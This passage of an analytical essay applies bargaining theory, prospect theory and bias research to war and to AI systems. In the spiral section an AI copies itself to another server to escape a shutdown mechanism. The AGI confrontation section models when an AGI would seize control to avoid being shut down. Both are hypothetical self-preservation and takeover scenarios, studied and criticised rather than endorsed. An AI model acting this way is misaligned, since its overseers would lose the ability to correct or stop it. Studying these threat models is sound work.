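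But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 conditions, all benign pairs should have cooperated in the second round, but the rate peaked at 54 percent, when players knew that two-thirds of their partners were benign. Benign players also refused to cooperate in the first round 43.4 percent of the time when cooperating was in their interest. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated, and they gained less confidence from a partner's cooperation. Some may have refused because they disliked risk, but Yoder and Haynes conclude that many were irrationally pessimistic. Offensive realism may therefore describe how some people think, even though it is a poor account of how rational states should behave.

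### Spirals that involve AI systems

AI systems could make intentions harder to read, partly because developers cannot reliably tell what goals a trained system has. An AI system that fights through computer networks might also do its damage in minutes, which would remove the time that let Britain wait for clear evidence. A government that feared such an attack might let an automated defence respond to ambiguous signs before a person had looked at them.

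Defensive and offensive preparations look very similar in cyberspace. Defenders and attackers both search for flaws in widely used software, defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. A government may break into a rival's network only to get early warning of an attack, but a rival that discovers the intruder cannot tell whether it came to watch or to destroy. Jervis's second condition implies that this similarity makes peace harder to keep.

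Attempts to control an AI system could set off a spiral too. Suppose its operators install a faster shutdown mechanism as a routine precaution. The system cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to treat the mechanism as a threat and might copy itself to another server. The operators would see the copy as an escape and a reason to shut the system down at once. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable opponent has less reason to strike first. A backup that the operators had agreed to keep might likewise give an AI system less reason to copy itself in secret.

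AI systems also offer an opportunity for reassurance that states lack, because developers can test the same system thousands of times. But Kydd's model suggests that good behaviour in harmless tests proves little. A hostile system with long-term aims would also behave well when it had little to gain by misbehaving, just as a hostile player holds back in the top row of the table. Higher-stakes tests would be more informative but also more dangerous.

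### A model of confrontation between an AGI and its overseers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a conflict over shutdown directly. An AGI earns a reward of 1 in every period it operates. While humans remain in control, they shut it down with probability p in each period. It can instead pay a one-time cost C to seize control, after which nobody can ever shut it down. It values each period at a fraction γ of the one before. Its two options are worth:

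- staying under human control: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- seizing control: γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.9 and C = 3, seizing control is worth 9 − 3 = 6. If the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per period, staying under control is worth 9.17, so the AGI cooperates. At 10 percent, it is worth only 5.26, so the AGI fights. Operators who become more willing to shut a system down can therefore give it a new reason to rebel. Saklakov keeps p fixed, but notes that the incentive to fight would grow if the AGI expected an imminent attack.

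Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the AGI would lose nothing by fighting, because rational humans would see this and try to shut it down first. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible but depends on trust. Neither side misreads the other in this argument, since Saklakov assumes that each knows the other's incentives. He also warns that humans might attack a harmless AGI because they wrongly suspect it. That would be a spiral in Jervis's sense, but it can happen only if the two sides' incentives are not common knowledge.

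The model assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, so it leaves out most of what the deterrence model is about. If an attempt could fail and failure meant shutdown, the AGI would need about a 92 percent chance of success before fighting was worthwhile at the 10 percent risk. Stronger safeguards might therefore prevent a rebellion by making it likely to fail, even if they also make shutdown more likely.

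Saklakov also claims that almost any AGI without a built-in aversion to harming or disempowering humans would have an incentive to take control, but his formula does not support this. At a 1 percent risk of shutdown, an AGI with γ = 0.9 would stay under control even with the cost of a takeover set to zero, because staying is worth 9.17 to it and taking over is worth 9. He also does not address Fearon's question of why the two sides could not reach a deal that both prefer to war. If both would be better off with a 1 percent shutdown risk than with a war, the operators could offer to lower the risk to that level, and the model does not explain why they could not make that promise credible.

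Saklakov argues that the facts the model assumes would be very hard to establish. To verify that an AGI would lose by fighting, one would have to solve its planning problem both with and without the option of a takeover. When an agent can observe only part of its surroundings, the time needed to do this can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that tests and simulations may still reveal something. But the results suggest that humans may have to decide whether to trust an AGI without knowing its incentives, and spirals occur under this kind of uncertainty.

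### Language models in a war game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how language models behave in what he calls a repeated security dilemma. In each period, every player privately chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. In the baseline, the players did not know that the game would stop after ten periods. Three variations added a third player, told the players when the game would end, or let them send public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

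| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All games | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The prompt ranked attacking a restrained opponent as the best outcome and mutual restraint as the second best. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, so war can break out even if neither side misreads the other's intentions. Only the prospect of further peaceful periods can make restraint worthwhile. When the models knew which period was the last, they could reason that both sides would attack then, that restraint in the period before would therefore gain nothing, and so on back to the first period. Gemini and GPT-5 made this argument explicitly.

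The wars also began too early to be spirals. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period, before either player had done anything that the other could misinterpret. The game offered no precautions short of an attack. Simulated nuclear crises, in which models can escalate gradually, are better suited to testing for spirals.

Fear did appear in the models' stated reasons. In one baseline game, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff." Sonnet, in the same position, chose to do nothing in order to signal cooperation. With three players, 33 of the 65 wars began with all three attacking at once, and the models' explanations mentioned the danger of someone else striking first more often. But fear of attack is usually justified in a prisoner's dilemma, because the opponent has a real incentive to attack.

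Chupilkin credits messages with helping the models build trust. In one inventive proposal, GPT-5 suggested that each side announce an attack one round in advance. But players could read each other's messages only in the following period, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version still began in the first period. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 before any player had read a message, so most of the reduction must have come from players knowing they would be able to communicate, not from what they told each other.

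## Prospect theory and risk-taking to avoid losses

In Fearon's model, half of a disputed territory is worth the same to a leader who held none of it yesterday as to one who held all of it. Most people would feel a difference, because the first leader has gained half and the second has lost half. The second may take a large risk to get the lost half back. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed a theory of choice that takes account of this difference, and scholars of international relations have since used the theory to explain why leaders gamble on war.

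### The parts of the theory

According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they expected or feel entitled to. They weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. They also become less sensitive as amounts grow, so the step from losing nothing to losing 50 feels bigger than the step from losing 50 to losing 100. As a result, they tend to take a sure gain over a gamble but to gamble to avoid a sure loss. They also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little.

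Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value of gaining or losing an amount x:

- for a gain: x^0.88
- for a loss: −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A loss that has probability p receives the weight:

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

A 50 percent chance of a loss therefore counts as about 45 percent, and a 5 percent chance counts as about 11 percent. The formula for gains is the same, but with 0.61 in place of 0.69.

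These numbers are medians for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The typical student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $202. The students received a flat fee and never lost money, but Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real payments made little difference.

### A leader who faces a sure loss

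Suppose a leader must either concede something worth 50 or fight a war with even odds of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 either way. If we leave out probability weighting, the two options are worth:

- conceding: −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4
- fighting: 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = −64.7

The leader prefers to fight, and would still fight if the war cost up to about 3.7 more regardless of who won. With probability weighting, the leader would accept an extra cost of almost 8.

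Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because every outcome is a loss and the factor of 2.25 multiplies them all equally. Diminishing sensitivity makes war attractive, because losing a second 50 hurts less than losing the first. Fearon thought few leaders had a taste for risk, but prospect theory implies that ordinary people develop one when every option looks like a loss. Each of the 25 students preferred the gamble in most choices where the probability of a loss was at least 50%.

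Loss aversion matters when a war could bring gains as well as losses, and then it favours peace. A leader who is content with the status quo and has an even chance of winning or losing 100 values war at 0.5 × 57.5 − 0.5 × 129.5 = −36, and so stays at peace. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* uses the theory to explain why it is easier to deter a state from acting than to compel it to act. Giving extra weight to small probabilities can also make leaders cautious. The students considered a 5 percent chance of losing 100 dollars as bad as a sure loss of 8, so a leader might do more to avoid a slight risk of nuclear war than the average loss would justify.

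### When both sides want the same half

The effect on bargaining depends on both sides' reference points. Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, added prospect theory to Fearon's model and compared reference points based on military power, an equal division, the status quo and a desire for everything. He found that bargaining can fail even when both sides have complete information.

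The table gives A's share in every settlement that both sides would accept in a 100-dollar dispute. The calculations assume even odds, use the 1992 value function without probability weighting, and treat the cost of war as money lost.

| Cost of war to each side | Fearon's model | Both expect half | Both expect everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | 47 to 53 | 37 to 63 | None |
| 10 dollars | 40 to 60 | 32 to 68 | 43 to 57 |
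| 20 dollars | 30 to 70 | 26 to 74 | 32 to 68 |

If both sides expect half, the bargaining range is wider than in Fearon's model, because each would hate to lose the half it already regards as its own. If both expect everything, each sees an even split as a loss of 50 dollars and faces the same choice as the leader above. Each then prefers war to the split unless the war would cost it at least 3.7 dollars.

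Claims that add up to more than the whole stake do not always have this effect. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects 80 dollars, while B thinks half would be fair. If war costs each side 3 dollars, both would accept any settlement that gives A between about 73 and 87 dollars, compared with 77 to 83 in Fearon's model. Any settlement leaves at least one side with a loss, but both fear losing much more in a war.

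In *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, Maresca (2025) subtracts the cost of war separately, without multiplying it by the loss factor, so the cost looks smaller beside the territory at stake. When both sides want all the territory, a loss factor of 2.25 then narrows a bargaining range of 0.4 to 0.6 to about 0.456 to 0.544. Loss aversion cannot close the range by itself in this model, but diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting can. With an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, no deal is possible at even odds if war costs each side less than about 0.098. The threshold in the first calculation is 0.037, so the danger of war depends heavily on whether leaders feel its cost as keenly as the loss of territory.

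Jack Levy argued in the 1990s that loss aversion also obstructs ordinary trades, because each side counts what it gives up as a loss and what it receives as a gain. With the 1992 estimates, a state would want gains worth about 25 in return for a concession worth 10, and so would its rival. Levy also argued that states get used to gains faster than to losses. A state that seizes a province soon regards it as its own, while the state that lost it still does, so both think they are defending their own territory.

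Politics may also influence reference points. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, observes that leaders are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good equally, which would favour the peaceful case in the table. But when a foreign leader makes threats, the same compromise looks imposed, and accepting it hurts the leader politically at home.

### Reading losses into history

Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applies prospect theory to American presidents. One case is Jimmy Carter's decision in April 1980 to send a military mission to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. Carter had already lost a great deal at home and abroad when Iranian students seized the embassy. McDermott argues that he took a risk to restore the earlier situation instead of accepting his losses and continuing to negotiate. The mission failed and eight American servicemen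 died.

Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) argues that great powers intervene in distant regions, and persist when the intervention is failing, mainly to avoid losing power or status. His cases include Japan's decisions for war in 1940 and 1941 and the American intervention in Korea.

The main objection to such accounts is that a historian can choose the reference point after the fact. The historian can explain a gamble by finding something the leader had lost or hoped for, and explain caution by deciding that the leader was satisfied. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that "no formal theory of framing is available," so prospect theory does not specify which reference point a person will adopt. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, faced the same crisis but opposed the rescue and resigned over it. A good test would establish each person's reference point from documents written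 before the decision, then check whether those who felt they were losing favoured the risk.

A declining state may also fight for the preventive reasons that Fearon described, without any unusual attitude to losses. In 1941 the American oil embargo was draining Japan's fuel reserves, so a war would have been harder to win a year later. Prospect theory adds to this explanation only if Japan preferred war to a settlement that was better than war's average outcome and that the United States would have kept. To test this, historians would have to estimate Japan's chances in the war and the value of a settlement that nobody offered.

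Laboratory gambles also lack many features of decisions about war. The students knew the probabilities, and no opponent was trying to influence what they counted as a loss. Experienced politicians may also choose differently from students.

### Do language models gamble to avoid losses?

In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. He wrote scenarios with a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. Each scenario had one version about an opportunity and one about a threat, and each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often the models chose either of the two risky options.

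| Scenario | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 11% | 92% |
| Border dispute | 32% | 75% |
| Border dispute, in French | 60% | 75% |
| Maritime crisis | 45% | 76% |
| Trade route | 18% | 12% |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% |
| Career change | 57% | 12% |

Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts the models' choices, but that those choices depend heavily on the subject. In the career scenario, the threat made every model more cautious. When he gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, the pattern disappeared. In the border dispute and the maritime crisis, the models mostly moved from negotiating to matching the opponent's actions and almost never chose to escalate.

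The two versions of a scenario differed in more than their wording, which weakens the largest result. In the opportunity version of the championship scenario, the teams are tied with two minutes left, while in the threat version the model's team is 15 points behind. A sure gain of half a point may decide a tied game but is useless to a team 15 points down, so a coach who cares only about winning should gamble in the threat version. The models may therefore have chosen rationally, since the goal in a championship is to win.

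In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models the same choices, worded as either gains or losses. In one scenario, the safe option was described as either saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 die. The models, all answering without extended reasoning, chose the safe option much less often when the text described losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

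The researchers then let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a model became less sensitive to wording.

Models that reason at length before answering appear less susceptible to framing, at least with simple lotteries. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an agent that maximises its average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, and were insensitive to whether the text described gains or losses. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and changed their choices with the wording even more than people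 did.

Other studies tried to measure the models' loss aversion directly. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lotteries that economists had used with people. The estimated loss factor ranged from 0.01 to 4, compared with 2.63 in the human study. For two of the models, prospect theory fitted the choices too poorly for the estimates to be informative. Replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" also changed the estimates.

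*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) obtained a better fit with nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. Prospect theory described the choices of eight of them better than the alternatives, but the loss factors were only 0.88 to 1.59. The theory fitted well largely because it captured small departures from expected value and a preference for the sure option when both options had the same expected value. When the models rated how single outcomes would feel, most rated gains more strongly than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared from their choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found a loss factor of about 1 in reasoning versions of Qwen3.

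Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. When all outcomes are losses, researchers cannot separate the loss factor from how consistently someone chooses, much as the factor cancelled out of the leader's decision above. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices. Both fitted about equally well, but one implied extreme risk aversion and the other almost none.

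The evidence that wording affects language models' choices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have human-like loss aversion. It is less clear that reasoning removes this sensitivity in a crisis. In Payne's border dispute, both o3 and the reasoning version of Claude took significantly more risk under threat, and calculating expected values did not reliably make models less sensitive to the framing. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But a real crisis would be described to an AI system in terms of threats and opportunities, more like Payne's scenarios than a table of lotteries.

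### What would set an AI agent's reference point

A person's reference point comes from what they own and expect, while an AI agent might get one from its prompt, its training or its task.

The prompt is the easiest to change. A government could tell its negotiating agent either to recover a lost province or to gain a new one, and the experiments on wording suggest that some models would take more risks in the first case. An opponent could exploit this by describing its offer as territory the agent will keep. But such wording does not always have the effect the theory predicts. In auctions where the best strategy is to bid what an item is worth, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave language models an initial sum and described outcomes as losses from it. The models bid further below their true values than before, the opposite of what simple loss aversion would predict.

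Training may determine how much the wording matters. Ge and colleagues compared related models with different training and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key reason why reasoning and conversational models differed. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek models were comparatively stable while the Llama, Claude and Qwen families often reversed their choices, and suggests that training data and tuning on human preferences may both contribute. Reinforcement learning that only rewards a higher average payoff gives an agent no reason to judge outcomes against a reference point, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the best choice unchanged.

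A task can give an unbiased agent something that works like a reference point. Suppose a developer gives an agent a score of 1 if it ends the 100-dollar game with at least 60 dollars and 0 otherwise. An even split scores 0. War costs 20 dollars and leaves the winner with 80, so at even odds it scores 0.5 on average. The agent would still choose to fight if war cost 40 dollars, and no split of the pot could satisfy two agents with this target. A deadline can have a similar effect by turning a disadvantage into certain defeat. In the simulated nuclear crises of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline. A developer could remove the agents' reason to fight over the 100 dollars by scoring them on how many dollars they keep.

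## Whether experienced leaders show the biases found in laboratories

Most of the evidence of bias so far comes from students and members of the public. The people who decide on war have usually spent decades in politics or the armed forces, beaten many rivals to reach their posts, and gained advisers who can check their reasoning. A defender of bargaining theory can therefore accept the laboratory results and still doubt that bias causes wars.

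This objection could mean that leaders don't have the biases, that their biases are weaker than other people's, or that the institutions around them cancel the effects. Each claim needs its own evidence. A leader could be much less biased than a student and still be biased enough to start a war, since an error of five percentage points was enough in the earlier example of a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A very biased leader might do no harm if advisers or a parliament could overrule the leader's decisions.

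### The case that experience changes people

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, argue that students are poor stand-ins for senior officials. They reviewed research on 18 traits that might affect political decisions and found some evidence that experience matters for six. Experienced people seem to be less loss-averse, plan further ahead in repeated games, anticipate other players better, use better rules of thumb and cooperate more. In one experiment, Swiss airline pilots trusted each other with more money than students did, but only when they knew the other players were also pilots.

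Overconfidence is the exception. American football executives overestimate the players they recruit, and chess grandmasters were more likely than novices to overestimate how many moves they could recall. A study of nearly 5,000 experts in many fields found that they tended to be too sure of their estimates. If this pattern holds for heads of government, experience makes them less likely to gamble to avoid a loss but more likely to misjudge their chances of winning.

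Experience also transfers poorly. Expert Go players easily beat novices at Go but were only slightly better than them at a related game on the same board. A president may have run in ten elections without ever managing a military crisis.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues apply their argument to two crises between the United States and North Korea. In 2002, when American intelligence found evidence of a secret uranium programme, most of George W. Bush's senior officials had little experience with North Korea. By the time North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, most of them had been through the first crisis. They argue that the administration's early approach was more forceful than its later one but signalled resolve less effectively. They reject the rival explanation that the Iraq War had made the administration tired of confrontation, because fatigue would explain fewer threats but not more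 negotiation. But North Korea's bomb had also increased the damage a war could do, which would give even a novice a reason to negotiate. Hafner-Burton and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a systematic test.

### Veteran negotiators who turn down money

In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues had 102 American negotiators and 132 college students play an ultimatum game over a $100 lottery prize. The negotiators averaged 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, and included former members of Congress and officials from the State Department and the Treasury. In the game, one player proposes a split and the other states the smallest share they will accept. Both get nothing if the offer is below that minimum, so a player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount.

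| | Elites | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $43 | $39 |
| Average minimum demand | $31 | $25 |

The elites behaved less like the self-interested actor than the students did. This is puzzling because the elites were also more patient and better at strategic reasoning, and players with more of either trait tended to demand less. LeVeck and colleagues measured strategic reasoning with games such as one in which the winner is the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random between 0 and 100 picks about 33, and a player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Elites were 29 percentage points less likely than students to choose as if at random.

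The more experienced elites demanded more, which LeVeck and colleagues suggest might result from learning. If newcomers don't know what others will accept, they make generous offers to be safe, so people who demand a lot do well and keep doing it. Demands did not rise with age in a separate online sample, so age alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. But 31 dollars matters less to a former member of Congress than to most students, so the elites may simply have been more willing to give up the money to refuse an offer they thought unfair.

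High demands need not prevent agreement if the other side expects them. The average offer exceeded the average minimum acceptable offer by 12 dollars among elites and by 14 among students. But the average student offer exceeded the average elite minimum by only 8 dollars. The experiment did not pair elites with students, but these averages suggest that talks between a veteran and a newcomer may be the most likely to fail.

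### Legislators and citizens answer the same questions

For *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel several standard tests of bias. They conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these biases as other people. The table gives the main figures from their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The number of politicians ranged from 154 in the first test to 382 in the loan test, and many more citizens answered the same questions.

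| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the risky health policy when the text described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the risky health policy when the text described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Extended a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Kept whichever economic plan was the status quo | 67% | 64% |

Describing the same outcomes as losses raised the share of politicians choosing the risky policy by 39 percentage points, compared with 35 points among citizens. This difference is too small to show that politicians are more sensitive to wording, but it gives no sign that they are less so. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, also found a framing effect among 440 local politicians in the United States.

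The status quo test used two economic plans, and the researchers varied which one they presented as the existing policy. If this label had made no difference, participants would have chosen the existing plan about half the time on average. Both groups favoured that plan to a similar degree.

The loan test shows the largest gap between politicians and citizens, but it is the weakest evidence of bias. In the scenario, a government had lent 500 million dollars to small businesses and was either 50 or 200 million short of full repayment. Officials asked for another 100 million and projected that they would recover both the new money and the shortfall. Sheffer and colleagues interpret votes for the new money as a tendency to keep spending because of money already lost. But someone who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes, and a larger shortfall meant more money to recover. The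 size of the shortfall had no significant effect on either group, so the gap may show that politicians trust official projections more than citizens do.

### When a small gap means little

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people. Kertzer tested whether each experimental treatment affected the two groups by different amounts. After he corrected for the large number of tests, only 19 of the differences (12 percent) were statistically significant.

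*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that Kertzer's result survived many checks but might mean less than it seems to, because if an experiment changes nobody's answers, elites and the public will look alike whether or not they think alike. Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 results that didn't fit the purpose, such as placebo tests. Of the 139 that remained, only 28 showed a significant effect on the public, and elites responded differently from the public in 12 of those. Of the 30 that showed a significant effect on elites, 19 showed a gap between the two groups.

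These shares probably overstate the typical gap. Many of the elite samples were small, and an effect usually has to look large to reach statistical significance in a small sample. Guntermann and Lenz warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

After combining similar results, they had 90 comparisons between elites and the public, 24 of which concerned well-established psychological biases. Before correction for multiple tests, the two groups differed significantly in 5 of those 24 (21 percent) and in 27 of the other 66 (41 percent). So elites resemble the public more closely in these biases than in their other responses, although small samples can miss real differences.

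### How sure are national security officials?

Jeffrey Friedman studied people closer to those who advise on war. His *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) gives the number of officials as about 1,900 and reports that statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only about 60 percent of the time. The officials also judged false statements to be true too often.

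If both players in the 100-dollar game overrated their chances of winning by 30 points, they could not reach a deal. But Friedman measured how sure officials were of their judgments, not how highly they rated their own side. An official who is 90 percent sure of defeat when the true chance is 60 percent is also overconfident, but that official's advice makes peace more likely.

False positives can lead to war more directly if leaders wrongly believe that a rival is building secret weapons. Lake's account of the Bush administration before the invasion of Iraq describes an error of this kind. Friedman's results make such an error more plausible, but they do not show that it caused that war.

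Elites can also misread people they deal with all the time. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A leader who makes this mistake might avoid a war that voters would have supported, so the errors of experienced people don't always favour hawks.

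### Do advisers and groups correct the errors?

Sheffer and Loewen note in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that politicians show the usual biases even though they have expert advisers and can suffer for poor decisions. But the politicians in their study answered on tablets and laptops during interviews, without staff to consult. The study therefore shows that years of working with advisers had not removed the biases. It does not show whether the politicians would have answered differently with an adviser in the room.

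The study did test one institutional pressure by giving some politicians a version of the loan question in which an election was a month away and reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Support for the extension was 81 percent in this version and 86 percent in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments comparing individuals with small groups. They tested several of the biases in Kahneman and Renshon's list, including the tendency to value a proposal less when a rival makes it and to take risks to avoid losses. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether the members decided as equals or under a leader. More diverse groups did no better.

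This makes sense if the members share the same bias, because discussion and averaging remove only errors that differ from person to person. Suppose the true chance of victory is 50 percent and five advisers estimate it at 50, 60, 65, 70 and 80. Their average is 65, so a leader who relies on it avoids the worst estimate but still overestimates the chance of victory. Governments have other safeguards, such as intelligence agencies that report separately and legislatures that control money, but experiments on small groups provide little evidence about those. Leaders can also weaken a safeguard by appointing advisers who already agree with them.

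Training may work better than discussion. In Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgments. This is encouraging, but an official in a crisis has less time to reflect and more reason to please a superior than one answering a survey.

### Would more capable AI systems lose these biases?

Just as practice might make people more rational, more capable or more heavily trained AI systems might lose the biases they picked up from human text. Practice corrects errors best when the results come quickly and often. A trader may learn from thousands of deals, but few leaders decide on more than one or two wars. Reinforcement learning can give a model far more feedback than any trader gets, but mainly on tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can grade a model's decisions about war in the same way, so improving them depends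 largely on whether good habits carry over from other tasks. They carried over poorly for the Go players, but Ge and colleagues' results suggest that training language models in mathematical reasoning helps them with simple lotteries.

Bias has not declined steadily from one generation of language models to the next. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The larger the early models were, the more often they gave the tempting answer, as people often do. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, which is the opposite of what a developer would have predicted from the trend in the early models.

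Further training can also strengthen a bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found stronger biases in models trained to follow instructions, including an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes over probable ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined where more than 30 biases come from by taking models initially trained on different text and swapping the instruction data used later. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data. This suggests that instruction training modifies biases a model already has, but neither study tested the long reinforcement learning used to train the latest reasoning models.

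Overconfidence seems especially persistent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after initial training but less closely after later stages. The newer models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident too. Like the elites that Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe, leading reasoning models therefore seem to handle gains and losses more consistently than novices do but remain overconfident. The resemblance is loose, because the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and Payne found that some reasoning models still took more risks under threat.

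Leaders and models also acquire their biases in different ways. Political competition selects among people who already exist, and it may favour the overconfident. If the chance of reaching the top is only 5 percent, a realist may decide not to try, while someone who puts the chance at 30 percent spends years trying. Training changes the model itself. Unlike voters choosing a candidate, a developer who finds a bias can penalise it and test the model again before giving it any authority. Damani and colleagues, for example, penalised misplaced confidence.

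But a developer has to look for the bias first, and a bias that remains after training will be present in every copy of the model. Ten human advisers have at least had different careers. If a government consults ten copies of one model, their answers may vary, but averaging them will not remove an error they share from training.

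## Fear, honor, anger and revenge

Emotion can contribute to war by distorting what people believe and how much risk they accept, and it can also give them a goal that only fighting satisfies. Evidence can in principle correct a leader who overrates the army, but not one who wants an enemy to suffer, because that desire is not a mistaken belief.

### Emotions that change beliefs

In experiments from 2000 and 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fear made people expect worse outcomes and prefer safe options, while anger made them more optimistic and readier to gamble. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a theory that only distinguished good moods from bad ones would not have predicted this difference. Lerner and Keltner attributed it to a sense of certainty and control, which angry people have and frightened people lack.

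Suppose fear leads each player in the 100-dollar game to estimate their chance of winning at 40 percent instead of 50. Each then values war at 20 dollars, and the bargaining range widens from 40 dollars to 60. If anger raises both estimates to 75 percent, the range disappears. But fear makes peace more likely only when people are afraid of losing a war. Fear of a surprise attack can make an actor strike first, as in the security dilemma.

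In *Emotional Beliefs* (2010), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer went further, arguing that emotion is part of some beliefs and not just an outside influence that distorts them. In his view, people who trust an ally or find a threat credible are more certain than the evidence warrants, and the extra certainty comes from emotion. Two governments could then see the same costly signal and reach different conclusions because they feel differently about the sender. This fits poorly with Fearon's account of signalling, in which a signal convinces because it is costly. Mercer's claim is also hard to test, because a historian must first establish how much certainty the evidence warranted.

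### When fighting is its own reward

Now suppose that both leaders judge the odds and costs correctly, but that fighting gives each of them some honor or vengeance, whoever wins. Let this be worth h_A to A and h_B to B. War is then worth p − c_A + h_A to A and 1 − p − c_B + h_B to B. The bargaining range runs from p − c_A + h_A to p + c_B − h_B, so its width is:

c_A + c_B − h_A − h_B

In the 100-dollar game, war costs each player 20 dollars, or 40 dollars combined. If revenge is worth 25 dollars to each player, war is worth 50 − 20 + 25 = 55 dollars to each, and no split of the pot can satisfy both. Even if only one player valued revenge, a value above 40 dollars would rule out a deal.

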